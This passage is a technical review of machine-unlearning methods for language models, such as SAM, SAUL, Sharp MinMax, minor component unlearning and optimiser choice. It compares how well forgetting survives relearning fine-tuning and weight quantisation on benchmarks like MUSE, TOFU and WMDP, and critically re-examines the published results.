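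The main results combine forgetting, retention and, on MUSE, privacy in a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. PRISM scored 0.86 on the books, compared with 0.75 for NPO with SAM and 0.72 for NPO. On the news articles, PRISM scored 0.52 and the other two scored zero. Yan and colleagues attribute the zero for NPO with SAM to poor privacy and the zero for NPO to a collapse in utility.

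The separate measures for the books make the effect of relearning clearer. Each cell gives word-for-word recall, then forget-set knowledge, then retained knowledge.

| Method | Before relearning | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.0 / 0.0 / 30.3 | 3.5 / 0.0 / 25.0 | 17.6 / 33.8 / 57.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 / 0.0 / 32.8 | 3.5 / 0.0 / 8.7 | 15.6 / 35.4 / 60.7 |
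| PRISM | 0.0 / 0.0 / 49.6 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 46.6 | 6.8 / 33.0 / 63.2 |
| PRISM without SAM | 0.0 / 0.0 / 45.6 | 4.4 / 0.0 / 13.5 | 16.7 / 32.3 / 60.5 |
| PRISM without projection | 0.0 / 0.0 / 32.6 | 4.7 / 0.8 / 1.3 | 15.7 / 29.1 / 58.4 |

In this test, SAM gave NPO almost no protection. After 100 steps, word-for-word recall was two points lower with SAM, but forget-set knowledge was slightly higher. Within PRISM, SAM reduced recall from 16.7 to 6.8, and the projection had a similar effect. Neither prevented forget-set knowledge from returning to about 30. PRISM's clearest advantages are that it preserved more knowledge before relearning and avoided the temporary collapse in the middle column.

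With SAM, retained knowledge fell from 32.8 to 8.7 in the first 50 steps of relearning, then rose to 60.7, almost twice its value before relearning. This initial drop is odd because relearning uses ordinary gradient descent, which is usually stable. A measurement at a single step can therefore be taken while the model is temporarily damaged, and low recall then is weak evidence of lasting forgetting.

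SAM didn't reliably stabilise the unlearning run. When Yan and colleagues continued training on the books, retained knowledge eventually fell close to zero with both gradient ascent and NPO with SAM. This is consistent with the derivation, in which SAM changes where the forget gradient is measured but doesn't limit the retain loss or determine when forgetting should stop.

### SAUL: sharpness steps with a forgetting target

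*SAUL*, from August 2026, supplies such a stopping rule and applies sharpness steps to both losses. If L(F, w) and L(R, w) are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, the problem is to minimise

max over ‖δ_r‖ ≤ ρ_r of L(R, w + δ_r)

subject to

min over ‖δ_f‖ ≤ ρ_f of L(F, w + δ_f) ≥ α

The retain perturbation raises the prediction loss on the retain data, so training must keep performance good even at the worst nearby weights. The forget perturbation lowers the prediction loss on the forget data, so the forgetting target α must hold even at the nearby weights where that data is easiest to recover. Each perturbation is a single normalised gradient step, as in ordinary SAM.

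The multiplier on the forget loss then changes to

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(α − L(F, w + δ_f)))

SAUL applies the augmented Lagrangian's adaptive weight, λ, to forgetting. Whenever λ reaches zero, SAUL skips the forget update but continues the retain update. It also keeps separate Adam statistics for the two updates.

On TOFU, the target loss was 10. If this is the usual average over tokens, a model at the target typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.00005, far lower than a retrained model would give most words in a plausible answer. The method can stop forgetting once it reaches the target, but the user still has to choose a sensible target.

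The main utility score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on retained fictional authors, real authors and world facts, as judged by GPT-5.1. These results are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Version | 1% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAUL | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| Without the sharpness step | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| Without the constraint | 57.3 | 68.7 |
| Without either | 61.2 | 52.3 |

The "without the sharpness step" version seems to remove only the forget-side perturbation, because its listed settings still include a radius for the retain side. This perturbation raised the score on both splits when the constraint was used. Without the constraint, it lowered the score by 4 points on the 1% split and raised it by 16 points on the 10% split. The perturbation's benefit evidently depends on the forget set and on how the method controls forgetting.

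SAUL wasn't always the best method. On the 10% split, adding the same constraint to Sharp Min–Max gave a score of 82.0, although Sharp Min–Max makes the forget loss sharper instead of flatter. On WMDP, with forgetting matched across methods, the MMLU score fell from 58.1% for the original model to 54.2% with SAUL, 54.0% with BLUR, which uses no sharpness step, and 41.4% with the method of Fan and colleagues. Sharpness steps are therefore not necessary for good retention, and applying them only to the forget loss can harm it.

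On the Harry Potter books, SAUL eliminated word-for-word recall and reduced the forget-set knowledge score to 0.8, but the retained knowledge score also fell, from 66.9 to 48.3. A retrained model scored 28.9 on forget-set knowledge, so SAUL removed much more of that knowledge than retraining would.

SAUL takes more computation than applying SAM to the forget loss alone, because each update requires four gradient computations. Unlearning TOFU's 10% split from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 267 seconds with SAUL, 221 seconds without the forget-side step, and 164 seconds with no sharpness step or constraint. Peak memory was 84.4 GB for SAUL and 79.9 GB for the simplest version.

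*SAUL* includes no relearning test and warns that robustness to small weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. Its experiments support the sharpness step as a way to preserve utility at a given level of forgetting, but they don't show whether that forgetting lasts.

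## Is flatness what makes unlearning hold?

Supporters of SAM say it makes unlearning harder to reverse in the finished model, and some say it also stabilises training. These claims need separate evidence, because an unstable run can still end in a flat region and a smooth run can still end in collapse. Relearning tests give uneven support to the first claim, with results ranging from a clear benefit in Fan and colleagues' WMDP experiments to almost none for NPO in Yan and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books. The claim about stability has much less evidence, most of it from image classifiers.

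### What SAM does to forget data

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analyse a small two-layer network much like the one Chang and Khanna studied. One patch of each image carries the class signal, and the others are random noise. The objective is gradient difference with a retain weight α between 0 and 1:

L = αL(R, w) − (1 − α)L(F, w)

Fan and colleagues perturb only the forget loss, but here SAM perturbs this whole objective.

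A filter in the network responds to a patch only if their dot product is positive. Otherwise the filter outputs zero, and the patch has no effect on the filter's update. SAM's trial step raises L, which for a retained image means making the image harder to classify, so the step weakens the response of the correct class's filters to that image's noise. With a suitable radius, the dot product with the noise turns negative, the filters output zero, and the network doesn't memorise the noise.

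The minus sign in L reverses the trial step for a forget image. Raising L makes the image easier to classify, so the response to its noise grows and the filter stays on. If the response is 0.3 and the trial step changes it by 0.5, it becomes −0.2 for a retained image and 0.8 for a forget image. SAM therefore avoids memorising noise from retained images but fits noise from forget images about as much as ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does.

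Tang and Khanna also prove that SAM learns the retained signal faster than SGD, by a factor proportional to the squared length of the signal vector. They conclude that SGD needs a retain weight larger by the same factor. This can't be literally true, because their theorems require α to lie between 0.5 and 1, and any two such weights differ by a factor of less than 2. A better reading is that SAM can work with a somewhat smaller retain weight.

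### Seeking sharpness on purpose

In these experiments, SGD often forgot more than SAM, while SAM kept more of everything else. Tang and Khanna's method, Sharp MinMax, tries to get both benefits by dividing the weights into two groups, according to the size of their gradients on the forget set. One group trains on the retain set with SAM. The other trains on the forget set with SAM's penalty reversed, so that to first order it minimises

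L_f − ρ‖g_f‖ instead of L_f + ρ‖g_f‖

This rewards a steep forget loss. The idea is that overfitting to the forget images helps remove those exact images, provided only some of the weights take part.

The tests used ResNet-50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each forget set contained about 5% of the training images, which the model had memorised strongly, moderately or weakly. An image counts as strongly memorised if models usually classify it correctly when they have trained on it but not otherwise. The score compares the unlearned model's accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images with that of a retrained model, and a perfect match gives 100.

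| Dataset | Method | Strongly memorised | Moderately | Weakly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gradient difference | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet | Gradient difference with SAM | 77.9 | 83.0 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet | Divided weights, SGD only | 73.4 | 80.9 | 86.3 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet | Sharp MinMax | 86.5 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient difference | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
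| CIFAR-100 | Gradient difference with SAM | 81.3 | 75.1 | 94.2 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Divided weights, SGD only | 70.8 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 76.8 |

On CIFAR-100, Sharp MinMax scored above 90 in most settings. On ImageNet it had the best average of these four methods, but gradient difference with SAM did better on weakly memorised images. Splitting the weights without the sharpness steps made results worse, so those steps account for the gain. However, the comparison adds SAM on the retain side and sharpness on the forget side together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

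The score also rewards excessive forgetting. It multiplies three factors, and the one for forgetting exceeds 1 if the unlearned model does worse on the forget set than a retrained model would. If the retrained model classifies 40% of the forget images correctly and the unlearned model none, that factor is 1.4. The unlearned model could then lose 15 percentage points of accuracy on both retained and test images and still score 101. This may inflate the score of a method that deliberately overfits to forgetting.

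### Does SAM steady the run?

Tang and Khanna lowered the retain weight α step by step and recorded the final score at each value. Scores collapsed first and furthest for models trained and unlearned with SGD, and last for models that used a variant of SAM in both stages. But the scores began to collapse before α had dropped to 0.93, which is the retain set's share of the data and a weight the theorems treat as sufficient.

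The most striking case is SCRUB, which alternates passes of ascent and descent. On weakly memorised CIFAR-100 images, SCRUB scored 12.7 with SGD and 97.6 with the SAM variant. A retrained model should still classify most such images correctly, so the 12.7 must come mainly from lost accuracy on other images. SAM seems to have prevented a collapse here, and it did the same when SCRUB started from three other models. On strongly memorised images, though, SAM lowered SCRUB's score from 58.4 to 50.3.

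These results show that SAM can widen the range of settings in which a run ends well. Every figure is a final score, so the results don't show whether the losses fluctuated less during training. NPO with SAM failed when Yan and colleagues kept training, which suggests that any protection from SAM is temporary.

### Why flat and sharp forget losses can both work

The apparent disagreement between Sharp MinMax and Fan and colleagues, who make the forget loss flatter, comes mostly from their different aims. Tang and Khanna want to remove particular images while the model goes on recognising similar ones, so forgetting should be narrow, and a solution that overfits to the removed images is useful. A developer removing knowledge of weapons wants forgetting to extend to new questions and survive later changes to the weights, so narrow forgetting would be a defect.

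The tests also differ. The image scores measure the model at the end of unlearning, before anyone tries to reverse it. In *SAUL*'s tests on TOFU, Sharp MinMax beat a flatness method when both had a forgetting constraint, but those tests also measured utility, not relearning.

If protection against relearning comes from a flat forget loss, Sharp MinMax should be fragile, but Tang and Khanna report that it isn't, because relearning mainly affects the weights assigned to forgetting. They also find that adding SAM to other methods reduces recovery. Testing both approaches for relearning on one language model, with equal forgetting at the start, would be more conclusive than either set of existing results.

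### Sharpness is hard to measure

A network can become sharper without changing any of its predictions. Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017, and a model with two weights shows it. Let the output be uv and the loss ½(uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output and zero loss. The largest curvature at these minima is u² + v², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between one layer and the next.

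One unlearned model may therefore appear flatter than another only because the two networks distribute scale differently across their weights. Tang and Khanna's experiments use adaptive SAM, which reduces this problem by adjusting the perturbation to the size of the weights.

Scale still affects how quickly a model relearns at a fixed learning rate. In the example, a small gradient step near (10, 0.1) corrects an error in the output about 50 times faster than one near (1, 1). Flatness at the released weights can therefore slow relearning in practice, but an attacker can undo this protection by rescaling the layers or raising the learning rate.

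Plots of the loss landscape can miss sharp directions, because they usually show the loss along two random directions, and a random direction in a large model barely overlaps with any particular sharp one. If a model with a million weights has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all others, the average curvature along a random direction is 0.0001. The plot would look flat, although a short step in the sharp direction could raise the loss a lot. In Tang and Khanna's plots, SAM models generally look flatter than SGD models, but on strongly memorised images the SGD model looks flatter. Neither observation is strong evidence about the worst case that SAM tries to control.

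Since exact curvature is expensive, some researchers estimate it from the last layer alone. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines one such estimate:

B = ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²)

W is the last layer's weight matrix, h the activations entering it, and p the predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W raises all the logits equally, so the predictions stay the same, but B can grow without limit. For one activation h = 1 and two classes, the weights (2, 0) and (102, 100) both give logits that differ by 2, yet B is about 5,100 times larger for the second pair. Subtracting the average row from W removes this ambiguity. In 45 paired tests, training on the estimate without this correction changed the predictions of equivalent models in different ways.

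Another result in Opazo's paper is directly relevant to relearning, although the paper isn't about unlearning. Curvature predicts the effect of a small change only where the slope is zero, and a model whose average gradient is zero can still have a steep slope on every example. Opazo moved the last-layer activations of trained image classifiers by 0.1% of their length in the steepest direction. In all 10,240 pairs of model and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature estimate, and the typical slope term was 10.6 times as large as that estimate. In an unlearned model, the prediction loss on the forget set is high and usually steep, so curvature alone is unlikely to determine how fast the knowledge returns.

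### Averaging along a path

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, study flatness over much longer distances. Mode connectivity means that a path joins two trained models without a rise in loss along the way. For two unlearned models w₁ and w₂, they train a third set of weights, m, that bends the path:

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)m + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1

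The retain loss should stay low along the whole path and the forget loss high. (They abbreviate mode connectivity in unlearning to MCU, which another paper in this section uses for minor component unlearning.)

On MUSE, smooth paths joined models that NPO or SimNPO had unlearned with different random seeds, and forgetting and retention stayed good along the whole path. But a smooth path doesn't by itself show that unlearning succeeded. Smooth paths also joined models that had unlearned badly, and on TOFU, the paths became smoother as the forget set and the model grew, while forgetting became worse.

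Cheng and Amiri then averaged the weights of five models, the two endpoints and three points between them. With NPO, this lowered WMDP accuracy from 24.1% to 21.5%, which means little because both figures are below chance. More usefully, the averaged model kept its forgetting better than plain NPO after fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text. Cheng and Amiri credit the smoother loss that averaging produces, but their experiment doesn't separate smoothness from other effects of averaging and has no comparison with SAM. Fan and colleagues' weight averaging also slowed relearning, so averaging itself looks helpful.

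Models on the same smooth path can also differ greatly in ways the loss doesn't reflect. For RMU on the news articles, recall and knowledge scores hardly changed along the path, while the PrivLeak score ranged from −100 (severe under-forgetting) to +100 (severe over-forgetting).

### Changes that relearning reverses first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause of unlearning's fragility in the model's activations. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on forget-set text. A few components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller but survived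 relearning better.

Their theory gives the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses after T steps:

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. If cT is 5, relearning reverses 99% of the change along a component with variance 1 but only 5% along one with variance 0.01. The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting weights.

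This explanation is closer to the flatness explanation than it first appears. The formula has the same form as the one for gradient descent in a valley, with σ_k² as the curvature, so the changes that last are those in directions where the relearning loss is nearly flat. Unlike SAM, the method uses the activations to choose those directions in advance.

Minor component unlearning removes the average activation and the dominant components before computing the forget loss. Xiao and colleagues tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes a layer's outputs away from their original directions. They also combined each with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradients.

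The relearning test is stricter than most. It fine-tunes the model on 80% of the forgotten facts, for up to 100 passes, and measures accuracy on the other 20%. Improvement on those held-out facts is more likely to come from old knowledge returning than from new learning, so lower accuracy is better. Each cell gives accuracy after relearning, first with nothing added to the unlearning method, then with SAM, then with minor component unlearning.

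| Base method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biosecurity | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 / 53.5 / 53.9 | 49.8 / 49.0 / 48.7 | 64.3 / 65.6 / 54.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 / 49.2 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 33.0 / 39.5 | 37.4 / 36.6 / 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 / 47.4 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 48.5 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 47.4 / 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 / 28.5 / 31.6 | 29.7 / 31.4 / 26.4 | 39.4 / 36.9 / 30.9 |

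Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, but it did better in their results than that suggests. SAM had the lower accuracy in six of the twelve comparisons with minor component unlearning, and the averages were almost equal, at 43.9 and 43.5. Minor component unlearning was more consistent, helping in all twelve cases, while SAM helped in ten. One of SAM's results is doubtful, because its rows for MLP Breaking on cybersecurity and on dates are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

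SAM did little to protect NPO in this test. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy returned to 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it, close to the original model's 57.6%. Fan and colleagues' attacks used at most 60 forget-set examples, so SAM may slow relearning enough to help NPO against a short attack but not a long one.

A control experiment supports the emphasis on dominant components. With MLP Breaking and CIR on the cybersecurity questions, ignoring the top 32 components gave 31.6% accuracy after relearning. Ignoring 32 middle components gave 36.9%, and ignoring 32 random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as ignoring none.

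### Margins on forgotten answers

A simpler possibility is that most methods stop too early. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* measures the margin of a forgotten answer, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the point in the answer where the model is least certain. Across 14 methods and three sizes of Llama model, the unlearned model had a larger margin than a retrained model in 41 of the 42 combinations. The exception had lost its general abilities. Methods that left larger margins also produced models that relearned more readily, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.91.

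The fading gradient of bounded losses such as NPO explains part of this. But a relearner uses the ordinary prediction loss, whose gradient is largest on unlikely tokens. In the two-answer example, ordinary training at the same learning rate takes four steps to bring the answer's probability back above one half after 70 steps of NPO, and only nine after 1,000 steps.

Margin calibration, the proposed remedy, adds a loss that lowers each token's margin until it reaches the retrained model's. On TOFU's 10% split with a 1-billion-parameter model, the attack fine-tuned the model on 20 forgotten examples, and the test measured how much its output overlapped with the other forgotten answers. The overlap was 0.348 for NPO and 0.414 for NPO with SAM. Margin calibration reduced these to 0.246 and 0.201, respectively.

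SAM's poor result here isn't a fair test of flatness, because NPO with SAM had forgotten much less than plain NPO before the attack. Their average forget scores were 0.762 and 0.296, where lower means more forgotten. Margin calibration reduced average model utility across the 14 methods from 0.27 to 0.11. It was meant to match the retrained model's margin, but the average margin ended about 31 below it, so the method gains durability largely by forgetting far too much.

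The paper also proves a limit on how much relearning can raise the margin. If the attack takes N steps, none longer than s, then

margin after ≤ margin before + NsG + ½Ns²L + c

G is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the region the attack can reach, L is the upper limit on its curvature, and c is a small constant. The formula shows three ways to resist relearning. A lower margin gives the attacker further to go, a gentler slope reduces G, and a flatter surface reduces L. For short steps, the curvature term is by far the smallest unless L is far larger than G. With s = 0.01 and G = L = 1, each step adds 0.01 through the slope and 0.00005 through the curvature. The actual rise in the tests was 10 to 100 times smaller than the formula's limit, so the formula can't rank the three in a real model, but it gives no reason to expect curvature to be the main one.

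### Plateaus

Earlier work tried to slow harmful fine-tuning by raising the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, because a high ratio slows plain gradient descent in the flatter directions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the loss can still fall quickly if the starting slope is steep. Their method, BECON, raises the ratio but also creates a plateau, a region where the slope is small even though the loss is high.

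The plateau term penalises how much one short step of relearning would help:

L(w) − L(w − ρg/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖

Here L is the ordinary prediction loss on the data to be protected against and g is its gradient. This is very nearly SAM, because applying SAM to gradient ascent means minimising −L(w − ρg/‖g‖), which equals −L(w) plus this term. The other half of BECON moves away from flatness by deliberately increasing the largest curvature.

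In the WMDP biosecurity test with Zephyr-7B, one minus accuracy started at 0.74 for both NPO and NPO with BECON. After relearning on 60 examples, it was 0.37 for NPO and 0.64 with BECON. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare BECON with SAM in this test. Fan and colleagues reported 0.45 for SAM and 0.37 for plain NPO on the same benchmark with the same number of examples. The comparison favours BECON, but the BECON and SAM results come from separate experiments.

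An ablation on a related task, keeping a safety-trained model from learning harmful behaviour, suggests that the slope matters more than the curvature ratio. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, 23.9% of the unprotected model's answers were harmful. Raising the curvature ratio alone reduced this to 20.1%, using the plateau term alone reduced it to 10.4%, and using both reduced it to 3.7%.

A plateau protects a model only until the attacker's fine-tuning reaches its edge. Adam can cross the plateau without slowing down because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on harmful data alone, 1% of its answers were harmful after five passes, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased the figure from 1% to 34%.

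## Does the choice of optimiser matter?

Because Adam can cross a plateau that would stall plain gradient descent, a model's protection depends partly on the optimiser the attacker uses. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to slow relearning by gradient descent, but on the image generator Stable Diffusion it resisted relearning with Adam no better than existing methods. The developer's choice of optimiser for unlearning may matter too, and researchers disagree about whether using more information about the loss helps.

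### What information each optimiser uses

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, rank optimisers by "grade", the amount of information about the loss that each one uses.

| Optimiser | Information | Change to each weight per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia (second-order) | Gradient and estimated curvature | Average gradient divided by curvature, up to a cap |
| Adam (first-order) | Gradient | Average gradient divided by its recent size |
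| 8-bit Adam | Gradient, compressed | Adam's step in 8-bit precision |
| 1-bit Adam | Sign of Adam's step | Exactly η, up or down |
| Zeroth-order | Loss values only | Based on an estimated gradient |

This ranking is less clear-cut than it looks because, as *Spectral Unlearning* points out, Adam without its running averages also uses only the sign of each gradient. The main practical difference is that Adam takes smaller steps when recent gradients point in different directions, while 1-bit Adam always moves every weight by the full learning rate, η.

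A zeroth-order optimiser measures the loss L on either side of the current weights w, along q random directions u_i:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ_i [(L(w + μu_i) − L(w − μu_i)) / 2μ] u_i

Here μ sets the size of the trial steps. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1). The direction (1, 1) gives the estimate (4, 4), and (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Their average is the true gradient, but each estimate alone is poor. In a model with billions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so most of each step is noise.

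The estimate also smooths the loss. With one weight, the expression in square brackets is exactly the slope of the average loss between w − μ and w + μ. Suppose the forget loss is 0 inside two holes, one 0.02 wide and the other 1 wide, and is 1 everywhere else. With μ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.9 at the centre of the narrow hole and 0 at the centre of the wide one. The optimiser is therefore less likely to settle in the narrow hole. With many weights, averaging over random directions has the same effect, which links zeroth-order optimisation to randomised smoothing.

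Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* that the two-point estimate favours solutions where the sum of the curvatures is small. Their convergence rates apply to smooth convex functions, but a language model's unlearning loss is not convex.

### The case for using curvature

The argument for second-order methods comes from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if some of its training data were removed. The estimate is

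w_retrained ≈ w + H⁻¹∇L(F, w)

where H is the Hessian of the full training loss and L(F, w) is the loss on the forget set. Suppose the forget loss is ½(w − 1)² and the retain loss is 1.5w². Training on both gives w = 0.25, and retraining on the retain set alone gives 0. At 0.25 the forget slope is −0.75 and the total curvature is 4, so the formula moves w to 0.0625, three-quarters of the way to the retrained model.

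This formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. In 2024, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, used that connection to replace the single large correction with many small steps of Sophia:

w ← w − η clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, h is a running average of each weight's estimated curvature, and γ and ε are constants. The clip function keeps each weight's change between −η and η. Without it, a curvature estimate near zero could produce a very large step.

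On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B-chat, Sophia made gradient difference much more effective at forgetting. Forget-set accuracy fell from 85.3% to 10.3% with Sophia and to 72.8% with the first-order optimiser, while retain-set accuracy was 72.3% and 76.5% respectively. With NPO, forget-set accuracy was 16.0% for both optimisers. The largest gain therefore came where the first-order run had forgotten little. The training curves show that this run was forgetting more slowly, so a longer one might have closed part of the gap. The Sophia model also answered one question about a forgotten author with a row of opening brackets, so its low accuracy does not mean that it resembled a retrained model.

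*Spectral Unlearning* later found a smaller and less consistent advantage for Sophia, using an overall score that combines forgetting, privacy and utility. On the 10% split with a 3-billion-parameter model, Sophia raised gradient difference's score from 0.38 to 0.58. With a 1-billion-parameter model, gradient difference scored 0.57 with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and 0.56 with Sophia, and Sophia lowered RMU's score from 0.69 to 0.56.

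### How rounding the weights restores forgotten text

Jia and colleagues did little testing of whether the forgetting lasts. One of the simplest checks is quantisation, the rounding test that Dorna and colleagues use. In its basic form, it rounds every weight in a block to a multiple of

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 0.08, Δ is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits.

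Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 0.0001, which is about ten full Adam steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.00001. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, the chance that this change alters the rounded value is 0.0001/Δ, where Δ is the gap between adjacent rounded values. That chance is 1% at 4 bits and 16% at 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that standard unlearning left more than 99.9% of weights with the same 4-bit value as before. The quantised unlearned model is then almost the same as the quantised original, which still contains the material that unlearning was meant to remove.

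*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how quantisation affects unlearned models on MUSE. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retained data reduced the score for word-for-word recall to 13.0. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 75.6, close to the quantised original model's 85.3, while rounding to 8 bits left it at 12.4. On the news articles, the more elaborate 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much as simple rounding did.

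Some recent methods do better on this test. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting largely survived 4-bit quantisation, with some loss of utility. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that recall of the forgotten text stayed low.

### The learning-rate dilemma

A higher learning rate moves the weights further, so more of them round to new values, but it is also more likely to damage the model. Unlearning runs typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3's pre-training rates were 15 to 30 times higher. Developers choose these low rates to protect utility, but rounding tends to erase the small changes they produce.

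Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this dilemma with SURE, which uses learning rates of 0.00005 to 0.0002 but updates only the modules with the largest forget gradients. For NPO with a retain loss on the Harry Potter books, SURE lowered recall after quantisation from 66.0 to 0.0, and retained knowledge fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference, the retain score was also reasonable, but it did not reflect damage elsewhere. Accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2% even before quantisation, and a trivia score fell from 6.7 to zero. The team describes SURE as highly sensitive to its settings.

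Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation for the recovery. Rounding moves each weight by up to half of Δ, which is often much more than unlearning moved it. If the forget loss is sharp, this movement could undo the forgetting. Their evidence includes a plot along two random directions, which can easily miss the sharpest ones.

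The new method rounds the most sensitive weights while computing the forget gradient, and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, NPO with a retain loss had a forget-set knowledge score of 51.4 after 4-bit quantisation. SURE reduced this to 35.9 and the new method to 34.3, and the new method also retained more knowledge than SURE (37.2 against 32.0). These results don't establish that flatness caused the improvement, because the method trains with the same kind of rounding used to test it. The method also helped with GPTQ and AWQ, so the benefit extends beyond one rounding rule.

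### The case for using less information

Lang and colleagues compared optimisers by running NPO on MUSE. Before 4-bit quantisation, forgetting was about equally strong with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and 1-bit Adam. Afterwards, it was weakest with Sophia and strongest with 1-bit Adam.

They then tested other optimisers, including signSGD, which uses only the sign of the current gradient, and AdaZO, a zeroth-order method. They also built a hybrid that alternates between Adam and AdaZO, usually every 20 steps, and finishes with AdaZO. The table gives NPO's results on the Harry Potter books before and after 4-bit quantisation.

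| Optimiser | Word-for-word recall | Forget-set knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 36.8 | 66.9 / 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 / 48.5 | 0 / 34.8 | 53.7 / 51.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0 / 30.7 | 0 / 25.8 | 35.9 / 52.5 |
| signSGD | 0 / 15.6 | 0 / 20.6 | 44.5 / 42.0 |
| SAM | 0 / 30.0 | 0 / 22.5 | 35.2 / 46.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 / 16.2 | 23.9 / 16.4 | 36.6 / 21.1 |
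| Hybrid | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54.8 / 38.5 |

With 1-bit Adam, rounding raised retained knowledge from 35.9 to 52.5, so it reversed much of the damage to that knowledge along with the forgetting. In the zeroth-order model, rounding lowered both forget-set and retained knowledge, so the forgetting appears durable partly because the model is weaker overall.

The hybrid did very well on the books but less well on the news articles. With gradient difference, quantisation raised the hybrid's forget-set knowledge on the news articles from 25.7 to 40.0, and Adam's from 30.9 to 48.2. With NPO, the hybrid scored 32.0 after quantisation and Adam scored 50.0.

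In relearning tests on MUSE, models unlearned with the zeroth-order method regained the least knowledge after 100 steps, while signSGD and 1-bit Adam only occasionally resisted relearning better than Adam. On WMDP, where relearning made several passes over 40 forget-set examples, the hybrid allowed less recovery than SAM. The zeroth-order method eventually resisted relearning better than the hybrid, although it had removed less knowledge to begin with. The hybrid also resisted relearning when the data came from the retain set.

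The hybrid added little computation. Unlearning the books with gradient difference took 15.2 minutes with Adam, 17.7 with the hybrid and 30.6 with SAM. Zeroth-order steps need several loss measurements but no backward pass. Results were similar whether the hybrid switched optimisers every 5, 20 or 100 steps. Giving Adam twice as many steps as AdaZO made forgetting less durable, while giving AdaZO twice as many as Adam slightly weakened the initial forgetting.

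Using the hybrid or the zeroth-order method instead of Adam may sacrifice some general ability. For RMU on WMDP, the average score on three tests of reasoning and factual knowledge was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order method. For NPO, however, the average was higher with the hybrid (35.9) than with Adam (33.1).

### Flatter regions, or just larger changes?

Lang and colleagues attribute the durability to tolerance of noise, but a simpler explanation may be that the zeroth-order and hybrid methods ran for longer at higher learning rates. That should move the weights further, which by itself would help forgetting to survive rounding. The researchers searched learning rates of 0.000005 to 0.00001 for the first-order methods and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for the others. In the books experiments, the first-order runs lasted one pass over the data, while the others ran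 for up to 1,000 steps. On WMDP, the first-order runs lasted 150 steps and the others 400.

The comparison between Adam and 1-bit Adam is fairer, since both used the same range of learning rates, but 1-bit Adam still takes larger steps when gradients are noisy. Lang and colleagues suggest that compression acts as a "denoiser" by mapping disturbed weights to the same values. This argument seems mistaken, because the optimiser compresses its steps and does not round the weights.

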